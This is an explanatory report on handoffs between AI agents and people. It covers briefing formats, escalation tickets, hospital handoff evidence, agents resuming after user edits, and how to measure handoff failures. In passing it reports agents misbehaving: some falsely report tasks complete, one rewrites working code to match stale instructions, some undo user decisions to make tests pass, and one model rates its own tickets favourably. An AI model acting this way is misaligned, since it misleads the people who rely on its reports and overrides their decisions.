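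> I've made good progress on your Lisbon trip but ran into a problem with the hotel. Please take over to complete the booking.

None of this is false, but the user can't tell whether the flights are booked, what went wrong, or whether a hotel has charged the card. A user who responds by moving the trip back a day could lose the flights. An adequate briefing takes about half a minute to read:

| Part | Entry |
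|---|---|
| Decision needed | By 18:00 today, choose Hotel Tejo (£640, five minutes' walk, £50 over your limit) or Hotel Graça (£480, 25 minutes by tram, within your limit). |
| Goal | Lisbon, 12–15 May, hotel within walking distance of the venue, under £900 in total. |
| Done | Return flights booked for £310. The confirmation is in your email. |
| Tried without success | Hotel Alba (£560, walking distance) sold out while I was paying. It has no booking in your name, and your card shows no charge. |
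| Why I stopped | No remaining hotel meets both your distance and your price limit. |
| Permanent | The flights are non-refundable, so new dates would mean paying for flights again. |
| What happens next | Reply with the name of a hotel and I will book it. |

The decision comes first because it has a deadline, and some users can answer after reading only that line. The entry on Hotel Alba gives the evidence that the payment didn't go through, because a user told only that it "failed" may still worry about paying for two hotels.

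### Picking up an interrupted task

Even a user who wrote the original request may need a moment to get back into it. Psychologists call the delay before a person restarts an interrupted task the resumption lag. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for Goals*, explain it in terms of activation, which is how readily a person can retrieve something from memory. The most active goal directs what the person does. A suspended goal loses activation while the person works on something else, and it has to regain enough to beat its competitors before the person can resume. In their model,

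activation = ln(n ÷ √T)

where n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and T is the time since they formed it. If T becomes four times as long, the person has to retrieve the goal twice as often to keep it equally active. Someone who delegates a task and turns to other work has little reason to retrieve it at all.

A cue can restore a goal's activation only if the person has already associated the cue with the goal, so what happens just before an interruption affects how quickly the person recovers from it. In *Task Interruption* (2004), Altmann and Trafton found that people resumed faster when cues had been available immediately before the interruption. In a study by Trafton and colleagues (2003), people who had eight seconds' warning of an interruption used the time to prepare and resumed faster than people who had none, although those without warning improved with practice.

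Recovery continues after the first action, as it does for drivers. Altmann and Trafton (2007) measured more than 13,000 interruptions and found that response times kept falling over about the first ten responses, or 15 seconds.

These experiments suggest that an agent should restate the goal when it accepts a task and use the same words when it calls the user back. But the participants were returning to their own work. A cue can remind the Lisbon user of the £900 limit, while the briefing has to state that Hotel Alba had sold out, because the user never knew that. A colleague who takes over a stranger's task has nothing to remember, and may need hours instead of seconds.

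### When users don't know why they have to take over

The last row of the Lisbon briefing is there because real users have misunderstood what they needed to do for an agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who were new to agents attempt simple tasks with two commercial products, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Both products let the user take over the agent's browser, for example to enter a password, and then return control.

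During a task to make slides, Operator repeatedly asked users to take over and sign in to Google Slides. Some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, though Operator only needed them to sign in. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". Another had expected to see an outline before being asked to sign in, and didn't know that Operator needed an outside program to make slides.

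Other users didn't realise that the agent needed help. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't notice that it had failed. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves.

Shome and colleagues did not count how many people misread the request to take over, and experienced users might understand it better. OpenAI has also since merged Operator into another product. Still, the agent can address the misunderstanding in one sentence by telling the user which step they must do and that it will continue afterwards.

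### Signals in the background and a summary on return

A display can also keep the user informed before the agent needs help. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built one, *Sidekick*, for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. While the agent works in the background, a small window shows a screenshot, a one-sentence summary and a colour. A separate model compares the screen before and after each action to judge whether the action worked. The window turns yellow after four failures in a row, orange after seven and red after nine, when Sidekick also pauses the agent.

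When the user returns, Sidekick replays screenshots of the agent's actions with a spoken summary while the agent stays paused. It then uses colours to show which parts of the screen the agent changed most recently. If the user stays to watch, Sidekick reads out the agent's reasoning and marks each click as it happens.

In the experiment, 30 people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. Chang and colleagues instructed the agent to put two wrong scores in each column of 16, so that participants had errors to catch. A correct entry earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12. Each participant completed two eight-minute sessions without an agent and two with each of three displays.

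| Display | Total score | Spreadsheet score | Spreadsheet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window only | 148.3 | 78.9 | 2.51 |
| Chat window and a small window with text summaries | 138.9 | 68.9 | 2.32 |
| Sidekick | 162.6 | 98.4 | 1.31 |

People working without an agent scored about 115. Sidekick roughly halved the number of errors compared with the chat window (p < 0.001) and cut it by 44% compared with the text summaries (p = 0.004). Total scores were significantly higher with Sidekick than with the text summaries (p = 0.001), but its lead over the chat window was not significant (p = 0.079). Arithmetic scores and the time people spent checking on the agent did not differ significantly between the displays.

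Sidekick's spreadsheet score was 19.5 points higher than the chat window's. Correcting a wrong entry is worth 15 points, so 1.2 fewer errors account for 18 of those points, which means nearly all the benefit came from catching mistakes.

It is less clear which feature helped people catch the wrong scores, because Chang and colleagues tested all of Sidekick's features together. Twenty-one participants praised the colours, but the window changed colour only after four failures in a row, so two wrong scores in a column should not have triggered a change. The colours may have shown people when the agent was stuck, and the replay and summaries may have helped them find the wrong scores.

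The text summaries were not clearly better than the chat window. One participant said that the unchanging colour of their window "made it seem everything was fine". A status display that looks the same whether or not the work is going well may give false reassurance.

A diagram of the whole process may help someone who needs more than a summary. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, turned records of agents' work into graphs of linked steps and tested the graphs with 20 people who regularly use agents. The graphs improved their understanding and helped them detect errors. They succeeded mainly when they checked several kinds of evidence against each other, which is a reason to link each entry in a briefing to the email, file or test result behind it. However, they were reviewing finished work and did not have to take over an unfinished task.

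### What agents leave out when they ask for help

When an agent gets stuck, it often has to write the briefing itself. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as source files the agents had no permission to change. The agents could use a tool that ended the run and sent a person a ticket. The ticket described the obstacle, the evidence for it, the attempts to get round it, why the agent needed help, what it was asking for and when work could resume.

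GPT-5.6 Terra then rated 3,149 tickets from eight models. It classed 74.1% as ready for a recipient to act on immediately and the rest as needing some clarification. More than 99% fully described the obstacle, the request and the condition for resuming. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress, including what it had changed, what remained and what it had tested. These gaps accounted for 97.3% of the tickets that needed clarification.

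This is probably because the tickets had fields for the obstacle, the request and the condition for resuming, but none for progress. Chen, Zhao and colleagues recommend explicitly asking agents to report progress, although they did not test whether this helps. Even an agent that has changed nothing should say so, because otherwise the recipient has to check.

No person tried to act on these tickets, so the 74.1% is only a model's estimate of their usefulness. That model, Terra, also wrote some of the tickets. It rated 92.1% of its own as good, the highest share for any model, compared with 52.7% of Kimi K2.5's, although it was not told which model had written each one.

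Agents also asked for help late. After an average of 7.5 steps, agents without the tool had seen enough to know they were stuck, but they made another 39 tool calls, compared with 17.5 for agents with the tool. In ten runs, the agent asked too early, about a temporary problem that would have cleared after two failed calls. The entry on why the agent stopped should therefore record whether it tried again.

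### Evidence from hospital handoffs

Hospitals provide much stronger evidence on briefings for people, because researchers there have measured what happened to the patients. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. The hospitals taught trainee doctors to hand over patients at the end of a shift using a format called I-PASS, which has five parts:

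- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is and how closely the next doctor must watch.
- **Patient summary:** what has happened so far and the plan for treatment.
- **Action list:** what remains to be done, when and by whom.
- **Situation awareness and contingency planning:** what might go wrong and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the incoming doctor repeats the main points back, asks questions and restates the actions to take.

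The researchers compared 10,740 admissions during six months before the programme and six months after it. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. The spoken handoff still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no comparison hospitals without the programme over the same period, so other improvements in care could have contributed. There are still good reasons to think the programme mattered. The hospitals introduced it at different times, and the doctors who classified the incidents did not know which period each incident came from. Unpreventable harm hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 events per 100 admissions), which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. However, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

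Even if the programme caused the whole reduction, the study can't show how much of it came from the written note. Every hospital introduced the I-PASS format together with communication training, feedback from senior doctors who observed handoffs, and a campaign to keep the programme going. The written fields and the practice of repeating the main points back were also introduced together, so the study can't separate their effects. The doctors also spoke to each other, whereas someone reading an agent's ticket may have nobody to question.

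The Lisbon briefing does lack one part of I-PASS, a contingency plan. It should include what the agent will do if the user hasn't replied by 18:00, such as booking nothing and giving up the hotels.

### Delivering a briefing is not the same as understanding it

Repeating the main points back is also the part of I-PASS that software products tend to lack. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) examined how three products pass a conversation from an AI agent to a member of staff. Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add a summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. As documented, none of the three checks whether the person has understood what they received.

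They object that such a transfer shows only that information reached the person. The product's records would show a complete transfer even if a member of staff opened the conversation, missed that the agent had already promised a refund, and offered the customer a replacement.

Zhu and colleagues propose testing the receiving team before relying on a handover. The team would explain what the work covers, apply the relevant knowledge, find the right experts and identify unresolved questions. Testing takes time, and records of how individuals performed could become intrusive. The team might also repeat an explanation correctly without understanding it thoroughly. The proposal is untested, and Zhu and colleagues illustrate it only with hypothetical cases.

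The check should depend on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. A user who replies "Tejo" has shown enough understanding for the agent to book a hotel. An engineer who takes over a half-finished repair to a hotel's billing program could be asked to apply the briefing, for example by saying which version of the code to restore if the current change fails. This would reveal more than asking the engineer to repeat the note, and would take less than a minute.

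### Escalation packages and a proposed protocol

Other designs specify what an agent should pass on. Xu (2025) describes, in *Agentic Metacognition*, a second agent that monitors the first for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or long delays. When the second agent predicts a failure, it gives a person the conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and a summary of the first agent's reasoning.

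A prototype raised the success rate from 75.8% of 512 runs to 83.6% of 517, but this is almost no evidence about the briefing. Only three runs led to a handoff, and only one of them succeeded, so handoffs can't explain 44 additional successes. The runs without the monitor averaged 10 microseconds, far too short for a language model call, so they must have been simulations.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for the messages that people and agents exchange when they share work. The protocol records each handoff as a distinct event in a permanent log, along with who assigned the task and who accepted it. It also distinguishes an agent that declines to make a decision from one that has stopped responding. When a person edits an agent's draft, the log can keep the exact changes and the reason for them.

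The protocol includes a smaller alternative to a handoff, called a whisper. The agent asks a specific question, such as whether to refund a customer or replace the product, and gives a deadline and a default answer. A whisper would suit the Lisbon booking better than a request to take over, because the agent can do everything except choose which of the user's limits to break.

CHAP was still a draft in June 2026. Shahid and colleagues provide two versions of the software, and both pass the same tests of all 39 operations. The tests show that different programs can exchange the messages correctly, but not that people make better decisions with the protocol. The protocol's security section explicitly excludes protection against a person who approves something without reading it.

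### When a chatbot passes a customer to staff

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a customer service experiment that offers evidence about what happens after people take over from an AI agent. In August 2024, Alibaba's shopping site Taobao randomly assigned 302 of the 647 workers in the experiment to supervise an AI agent that handled routine chats. The other 345 handled every chat themselves.

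An algorithm called in the supervising worker when a request exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in unprompted. Across all routine chats, using the agent shortened the average chat by 16.8% but lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. It had no significant effect on how often customers contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days.

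The researchers then paired each agent-started chat with a similar one that a person had handled throughout. The table shows the difference between the two kinds of chat.

| How the chat continued | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm called a worker: request too difficult | 4,879 | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Algorithm called a worker: customer frustrated | 954 | +40.8% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |
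| Worker stepped in first | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 percentage points (p < 0.1) | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 3,874 | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.86 |

Staff could rescue a chat that had become too difficult for the agent, but it took extra time. They did much worse once the customer was frustrated. In those chats, they replied more slowly, sent fewer messages, and did less to find out what was wrong or offer solutions. Their empathy, as rated by a language model, was about the same as in other takeovers.

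Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because the chats seemed beyond repair. The algorithm usually detected frustration late in the conversation, while workers acting on their own initiative stepped in much earlier. The researchers conclude that early intervention is essential.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the randomised design suggests. Alibaba randomly assigned workers, but not the reason for a takeover or its timing. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the chat, customer and worker, but everyone in the frustrated group became frustrated during the conversation, while the customers they were matched with may have stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy even if a human had handled the chat from the start, so the table probably overstates the harm done by a late takeover.

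The experiment also did not vary what workers saw when they took over, so it can't show whether a better briefing would have helped. A briefing could at least spare customers from repeating themselves by listing what they had already explained and which solutions had failed. Taobao could test this by randomly giving some workers such a briefing and comparing ratings and repeat contacts.

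## Handing work from a person to an agent

An agent can take over from a person in two situations. In the first, the person starts a task and passes it on, as when a traveller leaves an agent to finish booking a family holiday. Most of what the person intends is unwritten. In the second, called a handback, the agent starts the task, the person steps in, and the agent then resumes. The agent has its own record of the task, but the person's changes may have made that record wrong.

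Researchers appear to have studied handoffs from people to agents less than handoffs from models to people or between models. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) states that no existing coding benchmark let the user change the code during a task. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) says designers still have to work out how to make follow-up safe after a takeover.

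### What the person has not written down

The traveller's bookings show what they chose but not why. The agent can see that the first two hotels are small and near a station, but this could be a preference or a coincidence. A model that hands over work leaves a trajectory that its successor can read, but a person records few of their reasons.

People may also not know in advance what they want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions in which developers rarely specified the task at the start and refined it as they went. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, some users leave decisions to the agent and others change the goal partway through. The most common type of user keeps the same goal but corrects the details.

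Several experiments have agents continue existing work, but some avoid the problem of unwritten intentions. In *SorryDB* (2026), AI systems complete proofs that mathematicians left unfinished in active projects. The projects use Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and mark every gap with the word "sorry". Each gap is therefore specified exactly, and the AI can check whether it has filled it. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) gives agents a research paper and its code with key functions removed. Those gaps are artificial, and the paper describes what the missing code has to do.

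The assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) reads a program that someone has begun, guesses what they want next and suggests a continuation. It must retype the existing code exactly. But it only makes suggestions, so the person keeps the task.

An agent may also damage the part that is already finished. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even the leading models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were few but severe, and the damage was worse in larger documents. Someone who hands over a half-written report should keep a copy and check the finished part against it afterwards.

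None of these experiments appears to vary what the person tells the agent about the unfinished work, so it is unclear what kind of note from a person would help most. KC and Budathoki did vary this information for handoffs between models.

### Measuring who has control

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied how people take control from an agent and give it back. Their dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 web tasks completed by 20 people working with an agent that ran on GPT-4o. Each person did ten assigned tasks, such as searching for used cars, and ten of their own choice. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the person could let it continue, pause it or take control.

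The paper reports 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps, but its averages of 1.6 human steps per set task and 0.9 per chosen task imply only about 500 human steps. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Three of its measures describe how control changes hands:

- **Intervention frequency:** the number of times the person takes control, divided by the total number of steps.
- **Intervention intensity:** the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
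- **Handback rate:** the share of interventions after which the agent acts again.

Suppose an agent is buying running shoes for less than $100. It takes three steps, and then the person takes two to set the price filter. The agent takes four more, and the person makes the final click to pay. With A for the agent and H for the human, the sequence is

A A A H H A A A A H

The person took control twice in ten steps, so the frequency is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. The person took three of those steps and the agent took seven, so the intensity is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. In one of the paper's tables, intensity is instead the person's share of all steps, which would be 0.3. The agent resumed after the first intervention but not after the second, so the handback rate is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%.

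The handback rate shows only that the agent acted again. It would still be 50% if the agent had immediately removed the price filter.

### Four styles and three reasons

Guo and colleagues used these measures, together with how late in the task people stepped in, to sort the participants into four groups.

| Style | How often the person steps in | When | Gives control back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No clear pattern | Seldom relevant |
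| Takeover | Infrequently | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Consistently |

The sorting method returns as many groups as the researchers ask for, and they asked for four. With 20 people, the groups average five each, so the styles are better seen as useful descriptions than as established types.

Participants gave three main reasons for stepping in. First, the agent had made a mistake or was stuck in a loop. Second, it was doing something they didn't want, because it had ignored a requirement or they had never stated one. For example, some people who asked for toothpaste thought to name a brand only when they saw the agent choosing a different one. Third, the website was too difficult for the agent, or the person wanted to prevent an irreversible mistake.

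When a person hands a task back to an agent, the reason they stepped in matters. If they solved a captcha (a test meant to block bots), the agent can carry on with its plan, but if they changed the brand of toothpaste, they revealed a preference that should also guide later choices. The agent's log may show both only as clicks.

### Predicting when a person will step in

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each agent step, whether the person would intervene. They left out the hands-off group. People intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set.

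The paper's headline result is an accuracy improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over untrained versions of the same models, which did very badly. Untrained Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, was right at 23.9% of steps because it predicted an intervention almost every time. After training, it was right at 85.3% of steps, the same as a program that always predicts no intervention.

The published rates imply that the trained Gemma gave 16 warnings, of which 8 were correct, and missed the other 29 interventions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training, caught 16 interventions but gave 59 false alarms. The trained Gemma's F1 score for interventions was 0.302. Gemini's was 0.286, or 0.318 when it saw two examples and reasoned before answering. Training therefore made Gemma much more selective, but not clearly better than a general model at detecting when people want control.

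The researchers also built a predictor into a working agent, which then asked for help only when it expected the person to step in. Users rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than the earlier one across six questions about usefulness, effort and control. Their average rating for whether the agent saved them time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

Only 16 people took part in this second study. Four had used the earlier agent and 12 had not, so the comparison is mostly between different people. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two agents. The four out of 20 who accepted the invitation to return may also have been more enthusiastic than the others.

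Guo and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to predicting interventions, but the new agent also interrupted people less. They did not test an agent that interrupted equally rarely but at random moments, and people might have liked it just as much. The study also reports people's opinions, but not whether they completed more tasks correctly.

### Editing while the agent works

In CowCorpus, control passes back and forth between the person and the agent. For *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied people and agents who work at the same time. They built an agent for Figma, a design program where several users can edit the same canvas, and made each of its steps visible there.

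Ten professional designers tried the first version. Watching the agent made them want to help, for instance by showing it a change instead of describing it. But the agent couldn't tell their edits from its own, so it sometimes misread or reversed them. Designers whose edits were misread or reversed stopped intervening while the agent worked.

The second version, CLEO, keeps track of who changed what. While CLEO is working, a language model compares the canvas with what CLEO's commands should have produced and attributes any difference to the user. When CLEO starts a new request, it also checks for edits made since it last stopped. Its instructions tell it not to undo the user's changes unless asked and to skip anything the user has already done. It revises its plan only if an edit conflicts with the overall direction.

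Twelve other designers used CLEO for two tasks, and the next day they watched recordings and explained what they had done. The researchers analysed 255 turns, each made up of one request and the agent's response. Designers worked alongside the agent in 33.7% of the turns, gave it new instructions in 26.7% and stopped it in 7.1%. In 69.4%, they left it alone for at least part of the time.

When the designers worked alongside the agent, they did five different things, and the researchers suggest a different response to each.

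| What the designer did | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Edited something to demonstrate a change | Apply the change to similar elements |
| Edited the element the agent was working on | Keep the change local |
| Completed a step the agent had not reached | Remove that step from the plan |
| Copied the unfinished design to develop separately | Leave the copy alone and continue with the original |
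| Copied part of the design for use elsewhere | Preserve that part and continue |

The first two can look identical on the canvas. A designer who widens the gap between two buttons could be correcting that pair or giving an example for every pair on the page. CLEO is instructed not to change its plan for minor styling edits, so a designer who meant the gap as an example would probably have to say so.

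The study is good evidence of what designers want to do when an agent lets them, but it does not show that CLEO works better than the first version, because different people used the two versions for different tasks. The researchers did not report how often CLEO attributed edits correctly or whether the designs were better. CLEO receives detailed information only about the outermost elements on the canvas, so it may miss changes inside them.

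*OpenGCUA* (2026) points out that when a user and an agent share a whole computer, the user may keep working while the agent runs, so the agent can't assume it has the mouse, keyboard or front window to itself.

### When the person's change is wrong

CLEO treats a user's edits as correct. This is reasonable in design, where the user's taste largely decides what is correct, but in programming a user's edit can break the program. Tan and colleagues found that 59.0% of the sessions in *SWE-chat* contained changes attributed to the user, so coding agents often have to deal with user edits.

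One study tested nine models on 200 repairs from SWE-bench Verified. When the agent reached the important part of the code, software inserted a small edit that looked plausible but conflicted with the repair. A simulated user then claimed to have made the edit and defended it. This happened up to three times per task, and the third message told the agent to stop reversing the change.

The conflicting edits reduced the average solve rate by 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost less than two points, but Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Helpful edits, each a correct but incomplete step towards the repair, changed the average by only 0.1 points, so the harm came from the conflict rather than the interruption.

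In 63.3% of the 526 examined runs where an agent failed a task it had solved without the user's edits, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Opus left that code active in only 17.2% of its failures. More often, it replaced the edit with other incorrect code.

The test judged agents against the original request, so an agent that kept an edit because the simulated user insisted counted as failing. In a real project, the user might have changed their mind about the goal, and the agent would then be right to keep the edit. An agent often can't tell from the code alone whether an edit was deliberate or a mistake.

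*SyncMind* (2025) tests another version of the problem, in which an agent starts with an outdated picture of shared code and can inspect the code or ask a collaborator for help. It is hard to say how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,623 failures that users described on Reddit, and only 35 involved an agent that did not adapt when circumstances changed. But how often a type of failure was reported on Reddit had almost no correlation with how often participants in a separate survey had experienced it. Users may also find it hard to recognise when an outdated plan caused a failure.

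### A procedure for handback

The hotel billing program shows why an agent needs an explanation when a person hands work back. The agent had begun to count calendar dates and was unsure whether monthly invoices relied on same-day stays counting as zero nights. Suppose an engineer decides that these stays should count as one night, changes the code, and adds a temporary line that prints each result as a check. An old invoice test now fails because it expects zero. An agent that resumes without an explanation might make the test pass by undoing the engineer's decision, or keep the temporary line out of caution.

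Four steps would prevent this.

| Step | In the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mark what changed | "Same-day stays now count as one night. I also added a print line." | Inferred |
| Say which changes are binding | "Keep the one-night rule even if the old invoice test fails. Delete the print line." | Tested on a related problem |
| Have the agent re-read the current state | The agent opens the changed file and runs the tests before editing anything. | Inferred |
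| Confirm the remaining goal | The agent says it will update the invoice test and check the monthly totals, and the engineer agrees. | Inferred |

Software can do most of the first step, listing the changes, by comparing the files before and after the intervention. It is uncertain whether the list helps. Tan and colleagues compared silent edits with edits that the simulated user announced, using four models and a single run per condition. One model did slightly better when the edits were announced, and the other three did slightly worse. However, the announcements defended a mistake, so they are a poor test of an honest list of changes.

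*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) provides the evidence for the second step. It tested agents that had a file of standing instructions contradicting the existing code. The agents followed the code in only about 4% of 720 choices, but adding one sentence raised this to 91.4%. Without that sentence, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the outdated instructions in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

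The experiment shows that agents can follow a clear statement of what takes priority, but it did not test a handback, because nobody stepped in during those runs. A general rule to follow the code would have made the agents in *SWE-Touch* keep the user's mistakes, so the person needs to say which changes are binding.

The third step follows from the agents' failures in *SWE-Touch*, although Tan and colleagues did not test an instruction to re-read. More checks alone may not be enough, because in a sample of 90 runs, agents that opposed the user's edit ran a median of one test afterwards, whether or not they solved the task. The agent should start with the changed code and whatever depends on it.

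The fourth step catches work that the person has already done, as when designers completed a step before CLEO reached it. It also lets the person state a preference they have only just discovered. Hospital doctors similarly repeat back the main points of a handoff, but nobody appears to have tested this with an agent that resumes after a person. The step takes the person a few seconds, which is hard to justify after a captcha but easy before an agent changes a program that charges customers.

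## Measuring handoff failures in agent systems

The final result of a task is poor evidence of whether its handoff worked. Suppose an agent hands over the half-repaired hotel billing program with a note that omits the failed attempt at rounding up. A strong receiver may try rounding up, see the autumn test fail, and then find the right repair. The omission wastes the receiver's time, but the task still counts as a success. A weak receiver may fail even with a perfect note, because it can't write the repair. KC and Budathoki therefore separate how easily someone can resume the work from how capable the receiver is.

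A failure may also be caused by a mistake made well before the handoff, rather than by the receiver or the handoff note. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, traced 619 failed runs by desktop-computer agents back to the step where each went wrong. The error typically became visible 17 steps later. They then had six agents take over between 0 and 25 steps after the error, without telling the agents that anything was wrong. The best rates were 44.0% for noticing the inherited error and 25.5% for completing the task within three attempts. These rates don't apply to ordinary handoffs, because every case came from a run that had already failed.

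### Building a fair comparison

A test of handoffs starts with a rule for when to interrupt the sender, and the rule must not depend on how the task turns out. KC and Budathoki timed interruptions by events in the log, such as the first test result after an edit. An experimenter who picks the moments by eye may choose those where the work looks easy to resume.

The experimenter then has to save everything the receiver will inherit, so that every version of the handoff starts from the same place. This takes more than copying files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved alike, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and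 in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. The experimenter therefore has to compare at least one restored copy with the original run, because comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the fault.

Another way to recreate a state is to repeat the recorded actions from the beginning. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) did this for 708 continuations of coding tasks. In 707 of them, every recorded command succeeded or failed as it had originally.

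From the frozen state, the experimenter should change only one thing at a time, such as the note or the receiving model. Some differences will still be due to chance, which a control run can measure. Gonuguntla interrupted two models partway through coding tasks and continued each task both with the other model and, as a control, with the original one. When the larger model handed over early to the smaller one, the next action differed from the original run in 77% of cases, compared with 6% when the larger model resumed its own work. In the other direction, the figures were 74% and 35%. Without the controls, the two switches would have looked almost equally disruptive, even though about half of the second switch's apparent effect was noise.

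Recorded runs of each model working alone are no substitute for real handoffs. Gonuguntla used such records to predict how runs would end when the models were switched partway through. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real result was a success. There were only five such cases because these small models solved almost nothing. The reason for the errors is general, though, because once the receiving model departs from the recorded run, the rest of the record describes events that never happen.

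The table lists the runs to compare with the handoff under test.

| Comparison run | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Sender continues without interruption | Whether handing over was worthwhile |
| Sender resumes from the frozen state | How much results vary by chance or through faulty restoration |
| Receiver starts again from the original request | Whether the inherited work helps or harms |
| Receiver gets the files only | Whether the note adds anything |
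| Receiver gets the files and the full history | Whether the note left out something useful |
| Receiver gets the files and an ideal note | How much a better note could help |

An ideal note comes from someone who knows exactly what the sender has done and what remains, like the target state in HSC-Bench. If the receiver succeeds with the ideal note but not with the real one, the real note is at fault. If it fails with both but succeeds from a fresh start, the inherited work is the obstacle, and an earlier or later handoff might avoid it. If it fails in all three runs, the task is probably too hard for the receiver.

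Each published experiment covers only part of this table. Ganz and colleagues estimated fresh starts but had no ideal note. Li and colleagues did include one, but they left out the fresh start.

### What to count

A small set of measures covers most of the failures in the earlier sections.

| Measure | What to count | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Tasks that pass the final check | Unclear without the comparison runs |
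| Extra effort | Steps and tokens beyond what the same receiver needs with an ideal note | The note |
| Duplicated actions | Payments, emails and similar actions that the receiver repeats | The note if it omitted the action, the receiver if the note recorded it, or the timing if the outcome was still unknown |
| Omitted obligations | Required steps that nobody carried out | The note if it omitted the step, otherwise the receiver |
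| Lost restrictions | Notes that weaken a restriction and, separately, forbidden actions | The note in the first case, and the receiver if it breaks a restriction that the note stated clearly |
| False reports of completion | Tasks that the receiver reports as finished but that fail the check | The receiver, unless the note wrongly marked the work as done |
| Time to a correct next action (people) | Time from opening the briefing to the first action or instruction that a grader accepts | The briefing if a better one shortens the time, or the timing if the delay depends on when the request arrives |

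Several of these measures require someone to read both the note and the receiver's actions. In HSC-Bench, for example, two receivers repeated an address change even though the note recorded the first one, so the fault was theirs. Sun and colleagues likewise scored notes and actions separately.

The measure for people requires a correct action because, as with drivers, a quick first response may be bad. *Omo* (2026) describes a planned study with a stricter standard for people who return to an agent's work after a break. They must state the original goal, explain what has changed and give a suitable next instruction. The researchers will record unsafe instructions separately.

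### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter runs the same receiver twice on each of 200 tasks, once from a fresh start and once continuing another agent's work. The receiver solves 140 tasks from a fresh start and 124 when continuing the other agent's work. These invented results break down as follows.

| | Solved when continuing | Failed when continuing |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved from a fresh start** | 114 | 26 |
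| **Failed from a fresh start** | 10 | 50 |

The 164 tasks with the same result both times reveal nothing about which approach is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 36. If the handoff made no difference, about half of them should favour each approach. The test statistic is

χ² = (26 − 10)² ÷ (26 + 10) = 256 ÷ 36 ≈ 7.1

which gives a p-value of about 0.008. A gap this large would therefore be unlikely if the two approaches were equally good. An exact version of the test, which is safer with small numbers, gives 0.011. The estimated loss from continuing is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 14.

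Pairing the tasks makes a large difference. If the experimenter had used 200 tasks for the fresh starts and a different 200 for the handoffs, the same totals would give a p-value of about 0.09. Differences in difficulty between the tasks would have hidden much of the effect.

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 200 handoffs came from 50 tasks, each interrupted at four points, they would contain less information than 200 handoffs from separate tasks. The usual remedy is to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks.

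The result shows that continuing did harm, but not why. If the receiver solves 138 of the tasks when it continues with an ideal note, the original note caused nearly all of the loss. If it solves only 125, a better note would hardly help, and the experimenter should look at the inherited files or the timing.

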